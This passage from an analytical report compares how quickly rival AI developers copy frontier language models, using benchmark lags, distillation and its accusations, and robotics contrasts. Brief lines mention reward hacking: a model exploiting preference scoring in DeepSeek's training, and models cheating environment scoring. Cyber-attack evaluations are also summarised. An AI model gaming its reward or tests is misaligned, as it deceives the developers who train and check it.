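The lag in any single case depends heavily on which models are compared, so averages over several years are more informative. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap closed for a time in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini. The four months that Epoch AI measured for early 2026 is slightly longer than the earlier average but well within its confidence interval. The two figures are weak evidence that the lag grew, both because the difference is small and because Epoch AI changed its method. The earlier figure averages over levels of capability, so a long wait at a single level has little effect, while the later one averages over days.

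Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. This seems much longer than the open-weight lag, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The figures differ partly because the Chinese comparison counts a follower as equal only when it comes within one ECI point of the leader, while the open-weight test is more lenient. The stricter open-weight figure for early 2026 is six months, much closer to the Chinese average.

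The American government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's method resembles the ECI but works with individual questions, and it gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. It was 460 points behind OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If GPT-5.5 has an 80% chance of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 Pro should therefore have about a 22% chance.

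The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 less than two months after DeepSeek released V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. The official estimate of the lag thus fell from eight months to six, which shows how much it depends on when the latest Chinese model came out.

Sources disagree about whether China's lag is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap, while an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one. The Decoder also suspected that CAISI had a political agenda. In late November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put China's possible lag at up to nine months, citing export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown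 on distillation.

### Three rounds of catching up

An average gap can hide a cycle of widening and narrowing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling from 2022, reasoning from 2024, and agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, from 2025. In their account, each era begins when a leading laboratory turns new research into a product and jumps ahead. Rivals then work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap, until the next jump.

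To measure how quickly rivals caught up, Cloutier and colleagues chose benchmarks that mattered in each era, set the best score on each to 100 and averaged the results. At the start of the first era, Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, and an open model did not close that gap until July 2024. At the start of the second, DeepSeek's R1 was 12.1 points behind o1, and a revised R1 closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after the release of o1-preview. In the third, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era, which implies about 17 months for the first.

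Such a regular halving is doubtful. Epoch AI found that an open model matched GPT-4 in May 2024, two months before the date SemiAnalysis gives for an open model matching GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model. SemiAnalysis tested only a few selected models per era and may have missed an earlier match. The eight and a half months for o1 are also doubtful, since the original R1 had beaten o1-preview on the ECI after four months. With Epoch AI's figures for the first two eras, the lags are roughly 14, four and five months, which is one large fall after GPT-4 and little change since.

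The leaders also release models more often than they used to. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the average interval between frontier releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing the catch-up times they report by these intervals gives lags of about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 releases. By this measure, followers have not gained on the leaders, since they still match a model two or three releases after it appears.

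Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied ratings of 422 models on LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and its margin over the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 rating points of the leader more than doubled. Developers also tended to improve most in their weakest categories. A developer that was ten points further behind in a category, such as mathematics or creative writing, tended to gain 4.8 points more there with its next release.

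This evidence concerns the typical rival, whereas most of the lags above are for the fastest. But the margins could shrink even if the leader's real advantage did not, because voters may struggle to tell two very good answers apart.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026, many thought Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had ended the lag. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5, the strongest public model, on 12. It even scored above Fable 5 in Cloutier and colleagues' composite.

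scaling01 showed how far the answer depends on the choice of tests. On the Artificial Analysis index, where Kimi K3 ranked third in the world, it was between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind the American frontier. On the ECI, using a preliminary score of 155.5, it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. Tests of agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, whose makers set the weights by hand. Moonshot's own list was more lopsided, with 24 of its 35 tests covering vision or agents.

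Kimi K3 did much worse in cybersecurity. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes, tested it on 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. On average, the most capable American models turned 20 of the flaws into attacks that could run any code they chose, while Kimi K3 did this for none.

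These results are compatible because a developer can reach the frontier in programming and web design while staying months behind in mathematics and hacking. Moonshot had no reason to publish tests of its weaker areas. A high score also did not establish which model was more useful. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it and partly because benchmarks measure real work imperfectly.

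The near-tie was also brief. By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A follower is closest to the leader on the day it releases a model, then falls back until it releases a better one. Lags measured on release days, as in most of the headlines about Kimi K3, are therefore shorter than lags averaged over the whole year.

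### Public tests and private ones

Comparing public tests with private ones gives some idea of how much tuning shortens the measured lag. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models trailed closed models by roughly four to six months on the nine public ones and eight to ten months on the eight private ones, whose questions are wholly or partly secret. These figures come from about 110 comparisons, each measuring the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach a given score. The score thresholds were usually five percentage points apart.

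Tuning is only one possible cause of the difference. The private group includes some of the hardest mathematics tests in use, so its longer lag may partly reflect difficulty. Evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores. Some private tests were also not equally private for every developer, since OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath. The last two problems would make the lag on private tests look longer than it is.

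CAISI's results include a public and a private test of the same broad skill. In SWE-Bench Verified, the public test, models fix reported problems in well-known public software. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps secret, they rewrite a program in another programming language. The scores below come from CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation and its GLM-5.2 assessment.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
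|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

The Chinese models are six or seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test, SWE-Bench Verified, and about 35 behind on the private one, PortBench. The simpler explanation for the wider gap on PortBench is that it separates strong models from weaker ones better. Tuning to the public test could also explain it, but OpenAI would have to have tuned GPT-5.4 mini just as much, because that small American model has almost the same two scores as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most good models now score between 70% and 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, so even a large difference in ability changes the score only a little. The mathematics tests have the same problem, since DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both score 96% or above on all three.

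Comparing results on tests chosen by the developer and by an independent evaluator gives better evidence of bias. V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but it was eight months behind on the suite that CAISI had committed to in advance. The six-month difference reflects both tuning and the developer's freedom to leave out tests on which its model does badly, and the two effects can't be separated using the published results. Independent estimates of a four-to-eight-month lag are therefore more believable than the one or two months that a developer's own tables tend to imply.

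### Longer and messier digital work

Private tests can still be clean tasks. FrontierMath problems have definite answers and PortBench has hidden test cases, so both count as clean. Cybersecurity is closer to a messy task, because an attacker has to discover how an unfamiliar system works and one mistaken belief can waste hours, but the lags there are about the same as elsewhere.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on 70 narrow cyber tasks. In its results, quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI compared GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, so GLM-5.2's cyber lag is two months shorter than its overall lag. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*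 reported a cyber lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. It also reported a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

The length of a task seems to matter somewhat more. UK AISI found a slightly longer lag on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, than on narrow tasks. One of these simulated attacks has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times.

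Long software tasks show a similar lag. METR estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour. That matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier. On the ECI, Kimi K2 Thinking was just under seven months behind, under the one-point rule that Epoch AI uses for Chinese models.

Rivals may thus take a month or two longer to match a model on long, moderately messy digital work. This weakly supports the structure hypothesis, but these tasks lack much of what makes a taxi ride messy. The simulated network has no defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. The developer can also restart the model as often as it likes, though each attempt uses some computing.

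Rivals may soon succeed at a hard digital task even after a total failure. In August 2026, weeks after Kimi K3 failed to take full control through any of the 41 browser flaws, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update. The two tests differ in browser and budget, so the exact lag is unclear, but they suggest it is a matter of months.

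### Harder tasks, but no longer lags

The main cases since 2020 show no sign that lags have grown as models have improved.

| Leader's model | Rival's model | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Gopher | 7 | Rethink Priorities |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B | 23 | Rethink Priorities |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3 Opus | 11.5 | Epoch AI scores |
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V2 | 14 | Epoch AI |
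| GPT-4o (May 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | Cloutier and colleagues |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | Epoch AI scores |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, revised | 8.5 | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Kimi K2.6 | 5 | Cloutier and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GLM-5.2 | 6 | Cloutier and colleagues; CAISI |

Over the same period, the tasks became harder. GPT-5.2 scores about 154 on the ECI, compared with 126 for GPT-4, and developers now compare models on tasks that take a skilled person many hours rather than minutes. Yet GPT-5.2 kept its lead for less than half as long as GPT-4 did. If difficulty determined replication time, it would have kept its lead longer.

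Lags have shortened even after accounting for delayed releases, which would change the trend only if leaders now held their models back for longer than before. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, while the comparable delay for Fable 5 was about 114 days. Counting from the end of training, DeepSeek-V2's lag behind GPT-4 becomes about 21 months. Adding Fable 5's delay to the latest lags in the table gives nine or ten months.

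A better defense of the difficulty hypothesis is that the rivals changed too. Rivals in 2026 have more money, more experienced staff and better free software than those in 2020, and they can train on the leaders' outputs. Without these changes, harder tasks might have lengthened the lag. The record over time cannot rule that out, but it does show that any effect of difficulty was small enough for growing resources and easier copying to cancel it within a few years.

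Comparing tasks at a single date avoids much of this problem, since the rival and its resources are then the same for every task. Here difficulty seems to matter a little. Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the ECI as a whole, but on FrontierMath it had not yet reached the level of a seven-month-old model. FrontierMath is very hard but clean, so it can separate the hypotheses. Part of the extra lag may come from the questions being secret. Even if difficulty caused all of it, the hardest clean task on record delayed Kimi K3 by only a few extra months, whereas driverless taxis have taken some of Waymo's rivals many years.

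## What a rival can copy from a text model and from a machine that acts

Replication lags may be shorter for language models than for driverless taxis because the models are easier to copy. The argument has five premises: the training data are largely public, one published method accounts for most of the models' performance, one model's outputs can be used to train another, developers can test results immediately and cheaply, and they all use similar hardware. If these hold for language models but not for driverless cars and robots, they could explain the difference in lags without reference to task difficulty.

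### Public text and private driving logs

A newcomer can collect most of its text from the same public web as the leader. EleutherAI's volunteers assembled the Pile, a large training dataset, without funding, and Meta later used part of it for OPT-175B. Rethink Priorities estimates that the lack of ready-made data delayed EleutherAI's large model by only about four weeks (90% range, one to ten weeks).

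Robot developers have far less data to draw on. *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment* (Jayaraj, 2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners that about 300,000 hours of robot manipulation data exist worldwide, compared with a billion hours of internet video and 300 trillion tokens (words or word-pieces) of text. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, the robot data would amount to only 0.3% of the video. Much robot data is also private. Waymo keeps its cars' logs, and factory owners' contracts often restrict what a robot supplier may collect and reuse.

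However, public text is no longer enough to train the best language models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes how Western laboratories buy data from firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which earn billions of dollars by paying experts in mathematics, medicine or finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. A rival can't download this data, but it can hire its own experts, and the post argues that China has plenty of them, so producing private text data may take a follower more money than time. A driving company can also hire people to produce data, but it first needs a fleet of vehicles with suitable sensors.

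### Recipes, publication and secrecy

OpenAI published little about how it trained o1. DeepSeek explained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how it trained R1, and the main method fits on a few pages. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial, error and reward. The developer starts with a model that has already learned from a large text collection, gives it a question with a known answer, has it write 16 attempts, and lets a program score them. An attempt with reward r has the advantage

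A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so the method works only if the model can already answer some questions correctly. DeepSeek made 10,400 such updates to a forerunner of R1, and that model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The paper also lists approaches that failed, such as scoring each step of the reasoning separately, so rivals have fewer approaches to try.

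Details like these probably save a strong rival less time than the news that something works. Rethink Priorities estimates that knowing all of GPT-3's training settings cut the computing a replicator needed by about 8% (90% range, 1% to 20%). If OpenAI had released its training code as well, Meta would have finished two weeks sooner and the less experienced EleutherAI two months sooner. Knowing that GPT-3 existed probably brought forward similar work at Google and DeepMind by six months. Secrecy about methods might therefore have delayed OpenAI's strongest rivals by a few weeks, and a company can't hide that a product exists while selling it. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after the announcement of o1, months before DeepSeek's paper.

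Publishing a design helps weaker rivals more. The Chinese start-up 01.AI was eight months old when its model topped a ranking of open-source systems in November 2023. According to The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*, the company had used some of the technology in Meta's published LLaMA model. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said the company had still trained its own model from scratch on its own data, and that this training mattered most for the model's performance. LLaMA reduced the discovery part of 01.AI's effort, one of the four parts of a developer's effort, but the company still had to do the building.

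Robot developers also publish recipes. The company Physical Intelligence has released code that lets other teams run its model, adjust it with data from their own robots and test the result. But the recipe covers only the model's output, which a controller then has to turn into motion, often correcting the motors about a thousand times a second. Jayaraj, who runs hardware engineering at the farm-robot company Four Growers, describes a small four-legged robot that turned right cleanly but dragged its feet when given the mirror-image command to turn left. The code was symmetrical, but the legs loaded the body differently on each side. A rival who copied the code perfectly would have had the same problem, or a different one on a different body.

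The claim that a single training recipe accounts for most of a language model's ability was truer of GPT-3 than it is of recent models. Interconnects, a newsletter by the researcher Nathan Lambert, describes the stages Z.ai used for GLM-5 in February 2026. Z.ai first trained the model on text, then fine-tuned it (trained it further on selected examples), and then ran separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. Rivals can still read this recipe because Z.ai published it, but they can't get from it the training tasks and scoring programs that each stage needs.

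### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to match all the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to the next token. If the teacher gives one word 70% and another 25%, the student learns both figures, and so learns more than it would from the chosen word alone. Most companies that sell access to a model don't reveal these probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a developer who distils such a model has to train on its text alone.

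The developer first collects questions, often in areas where the student is weak. It sends them to the teacher, stores the answers, and discards bad ones by checking them against known solutions or having another model grade them. It then fine-tunes the student on the remaining answers, adjusting its parameters so that each token of the teacher's answer becomes more probable. The developer usually follows this with its own reinforcement learning. A rival with the teacher's weights can also train the student to imitate the teacher's internal activity, so releasing the weights gives rivals more to copy than selling answers does. *RAPID* (2026) tries to make this kind of training more efficient.

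The student learns much more when it trains on the teacher's reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta. After training on questions and final answers alone, the model solved 3.4% of a set of school word problems. After training on reasoning written by GPT, Claude or Gemini models, it solved between 52% and 55%. The benefit was much smaller on harder mathematics problems, where it solved 11% after training on answers alone and 12% to 16% after training on reasoning.

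Hiding the reasoning therefore makes a model harder to copy, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google began hiding Gemini's for this reason. But copying is still possible. In November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released o1-preview with its raw reasoning hidden, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which then scored higher than o1-preview on AIME.

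### What distillation saves

DeepSeek measured how well distillation works on models of different sizes. It generated 800,000 samples with R1, about 4 billion tokens by Epoch AI's count, and fine-tuned several open-weight models on them without any reinforcement learning. Epoch AI describes this as distillation with access to R1's output probabilities, but according to *DeepSeek-R1* the models learned only from generated text. An outsider who could see R1's reasoning could have done the same. The table gives the fine-tuned models' scores on AIME, on the easier MATH problems, and on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. The last row shows a model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead.

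| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, 32B, own reinforcement learning | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |

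For the 32-billion-parameter model, copying R1's answers worked far better than learning by trial and error. How far smaller students appear to fall behind R1 depends heavily on the test. The 7-billion-parameter student is less than five points behind R1 on MATH but more than 20 behind on the other two tests, so anyone who looked only at MATH would think it had almost caught up.

The savings in computing power vary just as much. Epoch AI infers from these results that distillation cut the computing power needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score by a factor of hundreds or more. Its evidence on broad ability is weaker. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can save several-fold computing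 power across a wide range of skills, though probably not tenfold. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power and a fourfold saving would still have the equivalent of only 40% of the leader's computing power.

A distilled model may also do well on the skills its developer chose to copy and badly on others. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's own "mini" models, which often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual recall.

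A rival also can't use a model as a teacher while its developer withholds it. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert points out that Claude Fable 5 appeared too late to have had much effect on Kimi K3 as a teacher. Kimi K3 nearly tied with Fable 5 on some tests, so that performance must have come mostly from older teachers or from Moonshot's own work.

The most important limit on distillation is probably that the follower still needs reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts. Generating them takes most of the computing power in this kind of training, and the follower has to pay for it. The Zyphra researcher adds that distilled examples mainly give the student its first successes, which a model can also get without them. R1's forerunner did so and came within two points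 of R1 on AIME.

### The accusations of 2026

How much Chinese developers rely on distillation is disputed. If it is the main cause of their short lags, those lags depend on American companies continuing to sell access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) makes the most detailed accusation. It attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (more than 13 million), Moonshot AI (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower can therefore begin learning from a new language model within a day of its release.

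Lambert, who has worked on Olmo 3, argued in Interconnects that DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. He thought the exchanges of the other two might have contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, and that this was enough to improve their models meaningfully. Still, he doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' later training, or that anyone could easily measure its effect on the lag. Teams have often found that training on a teacher model's outputs makes the student model worse, and working out how to use those outputs is a research problem.

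In September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cyber defence agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. In their advisory, quoted in The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, the agencies said the practice brought "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower costs. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and a double standard. According to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry also said distillation is a common practice that American companies use. The Chinese state-run outlet Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory contained no evidence.

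Reuters then reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. Its report, carried in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, describes distillation as widespread in Chinese industry and legal, but unable to reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

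The documents show that Chinese developers distil, but not how much longer the lag would be if they didn't. Blocking their access to the leaders' models would test this directly. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a block would cause a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories that lack the data of a large technology company. The leaders have not yet managed to block access, since Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

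### What an observer of a car or robot misses

A rival can train its own model directly on a chatbot's answers, but an outsider watching a driverless car can record only how it moves. Someone who films a driverless taxi slowing before a junction can record its path and speed. Only the company has the records of what the lidar measured, which objects the software recognised, what it predicted they would do, and whether a remote worker had given advice. A rival that trained a car to copy the slowing without knowing the cause might teach it to brake at the wrong moments.

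With robots, forces and failures are the hardest things to observe. Jayaraj notes that a camera may show that a robot missed, but not why the gripper lost the part, why a safety stop triggered or which recovery movement got the line running again. The most useful record combines the controller's state, the physical cause of the failure and the recovery, and usually only the operator has all three.

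A distiller can also choose the questions. MiniMax could send Claude millions of programming tasks suited to its training needs, and repeat any of them with small changes. A rival watching taxis sees only the situations that happen to occur. If a cyclist swerves in front of a taxi on a dry day, the rival can't repeat the event in the rain to see how the taxi responds.

The contrast is weaker when a chatbot's reasoning is hidden, because the rival sees a result without the process that led to it, much like someone watching a car. The small Llama model's score of 3.4% on school problems shows how little a student model may learn from results alone. Even then, a rival has the complete answer and can often check whether it is right. The contrast is also weaker when a robot is on sale, because a competitor can buy one, take it apart and attach sensors to measure forces and electric currents. That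 would reveal a good deal about one machine, but not the faults that hundreds of others had at customers' sites.

### Testing and hardware

DeepSeek's forerunner to R1 made about 5.3 million scored attempts in training, 512 for each update, and a program could check the answers without a person. If a robot needed a minute for each attempt, including the time to put the objects back, the same number would take one robot ten years of continuous work, or 100 robots about five weeks. A wealthy company could run 100 robots, so the number of attempts alone doesn't rule out quick copying. But robots wear out and need maintenance, and finding rare and dangerous failures takes far more trials than teaching a skill.

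Robot developers can avoid some of this with simulation. Agility Robotics trained the network that controls the whole body of its Digit robot in a simulator, completing decades of simulated practice in several days. Jayaraj reports that simulators are less reliable when a robot has to touch and grip things, because seals wear and calibration drifts. A rival may therefore be able to copy walking, which it can train in a simulator, sooner than factory work.

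Some text is also hard to test. DeepSeek had no program that could check whether an answer to an open-ended request was good, so it used models trained to predict people's preferences. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final round of training, because R1 might have learned to exploit the scoring if they had been used for longer. A follower can get some help by having a stronger model grade its model's answers, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude to do this. Robot developers can't buy comparable grading from a competitor's machine.

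Most language-model developers can rent or buy similar Nvidia chips, and a trained model gives much the same answers on any computer that can run it. American export controls deny Chinese companies the best chips, but some have found ways around this. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (November 2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in Southeast Asia. Buying answers from American models also reduces the need for chips, because the American company then does part of the computing. Export controls therefore create a shortage of resources that money can partly solve.

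A model trained on one robot arm may fail on another with different joints, motors or cameras. Even a single robot changes after installation, as cameras shift, grippers wear and dirt builds up over weeks. According to Jayaraj, a model may produce the same output as when it passed its tests, but that output is now wrong because the conditions of the job have changed.

### Video, shared data and common suppliers

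Developers have still shared some data and models despite the differences between robots. Google DeepMind's Open X-Embodiment project combined data from many institutions and types of robot, and training on several types improved results in some settings. Other researchers used 970,000 recorded episodes from it to train OpenVLA, a robot model that anyone can download. A newcomer can therefore start with much more than its own robots have recorded.

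People can also provide examples of movement without a robot. Nvidia reports that it trained its GR00T N1.7 model on more than 20,000 hours of video filmed from a person's point of view. If this works well, the billion hours of video on the internet become partly useful to robot developers, and the shortage of robot data matters less. Video doesn't record forces or motor commands, so developers still need robot data to connect a hand's movements on film to those a particular gripper should make.

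Suppliers that sell to everyone narrow the gap further. Nvidia provides robot developers with chips, simulators and models, and the start-up Skild AI works with two established makers of robot arms, ABB Robotics and Universal Robots, instead of building every robot body itself. These shared resources make a newcomer's first demonstration cheaper, but they help much less once a rival is at a customer's site and needs to find out why one machine keeps stopping.

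### Knowledge that moves with people

Some of what a rival needs to know is in neither the product nor the published papers. In Mansfield's industrial study, when imitation cost as much as innovation, the reason was often experience that no patent disclosed. Building language models also takes such tacit knowledge. Lambert reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher for distillation, and that even experienced open-model teams have had trouble switching to stronger teachers. A researcher who has already tried several teachers can save a new employer months of failed experiments.

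Researchers who change employers spread this knowledge to leaders as well as followers. Epoch AI notes that some have left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral, while others have moved from poorer organisations to richer ones. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Leaders can therefore gain as much from these moves as they lose. A move can also matter less than it seems to. DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving joined from OpenAI in October 2019, but he told Rethink Priorities that GPT-3 later gave the organisation a further push.

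Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving project (later Waymo), left in 2016 and founded Otto, which Uber bought the same year. Waymo sued Uber over confidential files he had taken. The companies settled in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020 without ever running a driverless taxi service. Hiring an experienced engineer from the leader was evidently not enough for Uber to match Waymo. The case is weak evidence that such knowledge is useless, though, because the settlement barred Uber from using Waymo's secrets and one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

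Knowledge about physical systems may be harder to transfer because more of it concerns particular machines and places. When a robot on a production line fails, a technician compares the last good cycle with the faulty one, looking for a change in position, current or the part's mounting, before blaming the model. An engineer who changes employers can take the habit of checking these things, but must leave behind the machines and the record of what went wrong on each one.

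### Frontier text models are becoming harder to copy

Rivals are starting to face some of the same obstacles when they copy language models. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) expects open models to struggle as the leaders move from programming into accounting, law and healthcare. Vast amounts of code are public, but the data for these newer tasks are more often private. The tasks also require expert knowledge and connections to specialised software.

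To train a model on such work, a developer builds environments, which are simulated workplaces with tools, tasks and a way of scoring the result. An environment for accounting might contain a company's records, bookkeeping software and a program that checks the finished accounts. The Zyphra researcher says the hard parts are making environments varied, preventing models from cheating the scoring, and reducing scoring errors. This takes a lot of engineering. A rival can't get that engineering by asking the finished model questions, so in this respect an environment is more like a robot company's test site than a web page.

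Lambert also describes how followers, often Chinese, get round the problem: they buy the same environments and datasets that the leading American laboratories paid very large sums for, but later and at a steep discount. That would keep the lag short as long as outside suppliers build the environments and are free to resell them. If the leaders instead build them in-house from their customers' private records, language models should start to show longer lags on professional work than on mathematics or programming, even though all of it is text. Lambert cautions that there is very little evidence yet on how open and closed models compare in these fields.

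## How interacting parts make a system harder to imitate

A rival may know almost everything about the leader's system and still fail to match it, because a part that works well in the leader's system can work badly with the rival's own parts. The structure hypothesis depends heavily on this claim. Management researchers have examined the claim with a mathematical model from biology, and others have studied how long manufacturers and armed forces took to copy one another.

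### The NK model

The biologist Stuart Kauffman developed the NK model to study evolution. A system has N decisions, each with two possible settings. Each decision makes a contribution to performance that depends on its own setting and on the settings of K other decisions. The modeller draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each contribution under every combination of those K + 1 settings. The system's performance is the average contribution:

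performance = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

In a simple example with N = 2 and K = 1, a driverless car has one sensor and one piece of planning software, and each works best when the other is from the same generation.

| Sensor | Software | Sensor's contribution | Software's contribution | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| New | Old | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Old | New | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
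| New | New | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The leader has both new parts. A rival with both old parts does worse if it changes only one of them. If it makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements, it therefore stays at 0.5. Researchers call this position a local peak.

The number of local peaks grows quickly with K. When K is 0, there is only one, and a firm can reach it by testing each decision separately. When every decision depends on all the others, changing one randomly redraws the contributions of all of them, so the new performance is unrelated to the old. A configuration is a peak if it outperforms all N of its neighbours, which in this case happens with probability 1/(N + 1). With ten decisions, there are 1,024 configurations and about 93 peaks, only one of which is the best.

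### Why small copying errors can be expensive

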